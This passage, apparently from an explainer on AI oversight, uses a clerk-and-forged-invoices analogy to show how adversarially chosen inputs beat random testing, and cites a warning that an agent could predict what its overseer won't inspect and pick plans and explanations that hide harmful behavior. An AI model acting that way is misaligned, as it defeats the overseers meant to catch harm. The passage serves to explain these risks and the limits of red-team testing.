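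The most serious failure happens when someone deliberately chooses the bad requests. A forger who learns that the clerk never checks deliveries will send invoices only for furniture that never arrived. The clerk from the first example passed the tests but lets through eight out of ten of those invoices, almost as many as with Anthropic's testers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could also cause this problem, by choosing plans and explanations that hide harmful behavior.

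A company can hire people to try to fool its clerks with forged payments, and use their best attempts as tests. This would expose weaknesses that random tests miss. But the catch rate would apply only to the methods those people thought of, and a forger could still find another.
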